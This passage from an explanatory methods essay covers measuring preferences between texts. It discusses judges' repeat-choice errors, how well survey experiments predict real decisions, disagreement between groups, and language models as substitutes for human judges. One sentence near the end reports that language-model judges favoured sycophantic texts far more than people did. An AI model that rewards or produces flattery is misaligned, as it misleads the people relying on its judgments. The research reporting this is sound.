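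|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 0.15 | 8.3 points |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 0.29 | 5.0 points |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 0.20 | 7.2 points |

These numbers are rough. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for repeat agreement would run from about 57% to 79%, and the 12-point effect could appear as about 5 to 9 points. The true uncertainty is larger because only ten people made the comparisons. Some of them may also have changed their minds over the three days. A judge who switched to "about the same" also counts as inconsistent, which a model with only two possible answers does not account for.

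Clayton and colleagues found that repeat agreement hardly depended on which attributes a conjoint question showed, so one value of $e$ is enough for a whole study. This may not hold for counterfactual pairs, because near-identical texts probably produce many slight preferences, which were the least consistent in the table. A researcher should therefore estimate the error rate by repeating some of the edited pairs, instead of using a rate from a study of ordinary responses.

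Some judges may also have no preference between near-identical texts. Suppose 45% of judges prefer the text with the attribute, 15% prefer the other one, and 40% have no preference and choose at random. Judges will then choose the text with the attribute 65% of the time, and repeat their choice 80% of the time when asked again. The correction, which assumes everyone has a preference, raises 65% to 69%, but only 45% of judges prefer that text. Letting judges declare a tie avoids this mistake.

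The corrected figure of 12 points is the better estimate of what visitors to Arena want, but the uncorrected 7 points may better predict their votes, because they presumably make mistakes too.

### Survey choices and real decisions

Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and voted by secret ballot. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used these votes to test survey experiments. In 2014, more than ten years after the referendums ended, they asked 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities to judge imaginary applicants described by the same seven attributes as in the leaflets.

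They randomly assigned each respondent to one of five designs:

| Presentation | Task |
|---|---|
| One applicant, in a paragraph | Accept or reject |
| Two applicants, in paragraphs | Accept or reject each |
| One applicant, in a table | Accept or reject |
| Two applicants, side by side in a table | Accept or reject each |
| Two applicants, side by side in a table | Choose one |

In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to lose than similar applicants from the Netherlands. High education helped by only about 3 points. The paired conjoint design, which showed two applicants side by side in a table, came closest to the real effects overall, with estimates within 2 points of them on average.

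It's surprising that this design beat the single paragraph, which most resembled the leaflets. Real voters judged applicants one at a time, so given Hsee's results, we might expect a side-by-side comparison to distort the effects. Hainmueller and colleagues had suggested that comparing two applicants might make respondents pay more attention, and that benefit may have outweighed any distortion. But their applicants differed in several ways at once, so the result supports conjoint experiments more than it supports pairs that differ in one respect.

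In a German study of hiring, survey judgments predicted real decisions much less well. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers offering apprenticeships. Applicants with Turkish names were 7 percentage points less likely to get an invitation than those with German names. Eight weeks later, 480 of the same employers judged nearly identical applicants in a survey, and the Turkish names made no difference.

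The survey also failed to match the real applications on a less sensitive attribute, so employers' reluctance to admit to discrimination may not fully explain the mismatch. Employers in the survey were 5 points less likely to invite applicants who had dropped out of higher education than those who had never started it. In the real applications, the dropouts did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. Restricting the survey to employers who were less inclined to give socially acceptable answers, or who took longer to answer, did not bring its results closer to those of the real applications.

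In *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, Möller and Petzold report that other comparisons between surveys and behavior are similarly mixed. Fu and Li think the Swiss survey worked because it gave respondents almost the same information voters had. That can't be the full explanation, because the German survey also used closely matched materials. Forster and Neugebauer speculate that surveys may predict decisions better when acting on those decisions is less of a burden. Interviewing an applicant takes an employer's time, while a secret vote places almost no burden on the voter.

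Voters on Arena also have little at stake, so choices in an experiment may predict their votes fairly well. Those choices could predict much less well whether people follow a chatbot's advice or pay for a subscription. A developer can test this by randomly giving some users the edited answers and observing whether they return more often. The Swiss and German studies are about judging people, so neither measured the gap between experimental choices and ordinary behavior for texts.

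### Disagreement between judges

An average effect can hide opposite preferences, and asking people the same question again helps separate this real disagreement from mistakes. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) had about 3,000 Americans read pairs of life stories, which varied in income, age at death and other respects, and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. People who saw the same pair four weeks later made the same choice 74% of the time, while two different people agreed only 61% of the time.

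If everyone had the same preferences and their choices differed only because of mistakes, those two figures would be equal. From the gap between them, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that on average 20% of people prefer the less popular story, but mistakes raise the share who choose it to 29%.

Researchers who estimate an effect separately for different groups, such as experts and laypeople, also need a separate error rate for each group. Suppose a caveat has a true effect of 10 points among experts and 12 among laypeople, but experts give the wrong answer 10% of the time and laypeople 25%. The measured effects are 8 points for experts and 6 for laypeople, so experts wrongly appear to care more about caveats than laypeople do.

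Such errors occur in practice. Clayton and colleagues found that younger, non-white and male respondents were often less consistent than others. They corrected 1,870 differences between groups in the eight studies they repeated. About 82% of the differences grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed direction. In one case, men and women seemed to differ by 4 points in their attitude to immigrants who had previously entered the country without authorization. After the correction, the gap was half a point, which could be due to chance.

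Comparing groups also takes more data. With two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect, so estimating the difference as precisely requires four times as many judges. Researchers also can't randomly assign expertise, so a difference between experts and laypeople might come from age, education or the kinds of questions they ask.

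### Language models in place of human judges

Replacing people with language models would make all these studies much cheaper. Abdel Haq and colleagues offer some of the best evidence for this replacement. They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs of life stories that people judged, and did so before publishing the human results, so the model could not have learned the answers from the publication. The correlation between the model's choices and a person's was 0.33, or 0.36 when the model reasoned first, compared with 0.22 between two people.

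GPT-5.4 was far more consistent than people and usually sided with the majority, which is the best way to guess a stranger's choice. It picked the majority's preferred story in an estimated 86% to 92% of pairs. Its results therefore do not mean that it knows people better than they know one another.

GPT-5.4 did less well at measuring effects. Longevity affected its choices about twice as much as it affected people's. Some of that difference arises because people's mistakes shrink the measured effect of longevity on their choices. Mistakes shrink the effect of income equally, so measuring longevity relative to income removes the problem. By that measure, longevity affected the model's choices about 45% more than people's when the model answered directly, though that gap could be due to chance. When the model reasoned first, the relative effect was more than twice as large as it was for people,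 so reasoning made the model worse at measuring what drove people's choices even though it improved its predictions of them.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found a similar gap between predicting answers and estimating effects in an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Participants answered questions about climate change, most of them after one of 11 interventions meant to influence them, such as a message about scientific consensus. Three language models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as simple regressions did. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points out of 100, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

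The regressions had an advantage in the comparison, because Li and Ji fitted them to real answers from people who had received each intervention. The language models were also small and old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. When Li and Ji picked the prompt that best reproduced individual answers, the errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine cases. This problem with choosing prompts seems more general than the result of the comparison.

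*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) explains that a model can predict ratings well but still misestimate an attribute's effect if its errors are related to that attribute. Suppose a caveat lowers people's ratings by 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. A model that rates answers with caveats 0.2 points too high and answers without them 0.2 points too low is very accurate, but it estimates the effect as +0.1, which has the wrong sign.

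The results for conjoint experiments are mixed too. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) used five models in place of the respondents in six published studies. The models often got the direction of an effect right, but they were much less reliable about its size, differences between groups and individual choices. Results also varied between models by more than chance would explain. The models may have seen the published findings in training, which should have helped them. But the five included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may do better.

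For judgments of AI responses, the evidence is less encouraging than for life stories. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model predicted users' strong preferences correctly 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Always guessing the more popular kind of response would have been about as accurate. The automatic judges also chose, far more often than users did, answers that used personal information, so they would have overstated how much people like that attribute. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* likewise found that language models chose sycophantic texts much more often than people did.

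Models are therefore useful for trying out a design or deciding which attributes to test first, but they can't yet replace people for measuring an effect. A safer approach, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration, uses people to measure the model's error. Suppose a model judges 10,000 pairs, and its judgments put the effect of a caveat at 10 points. People then judge a random 500 of those pairs. On these 500, the effect is 9 points in the model's judgments and 4 in people's. The model's estimate is 5 points too high on the shared pairs, so the calibrated estimate for the full set is 10 − 5 = 5 points.

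Calibration removes the model's bias on average, but it may not save much money. Even unlimited model judgments, weighted in the best possible way, reduce the number of people needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the model's choices and theirs. GPT-5.4 reached a correlation of 0.36 on life stories, which gives a reduction of about 13%, so a study that needed 1,000 human judges would still need about 870.
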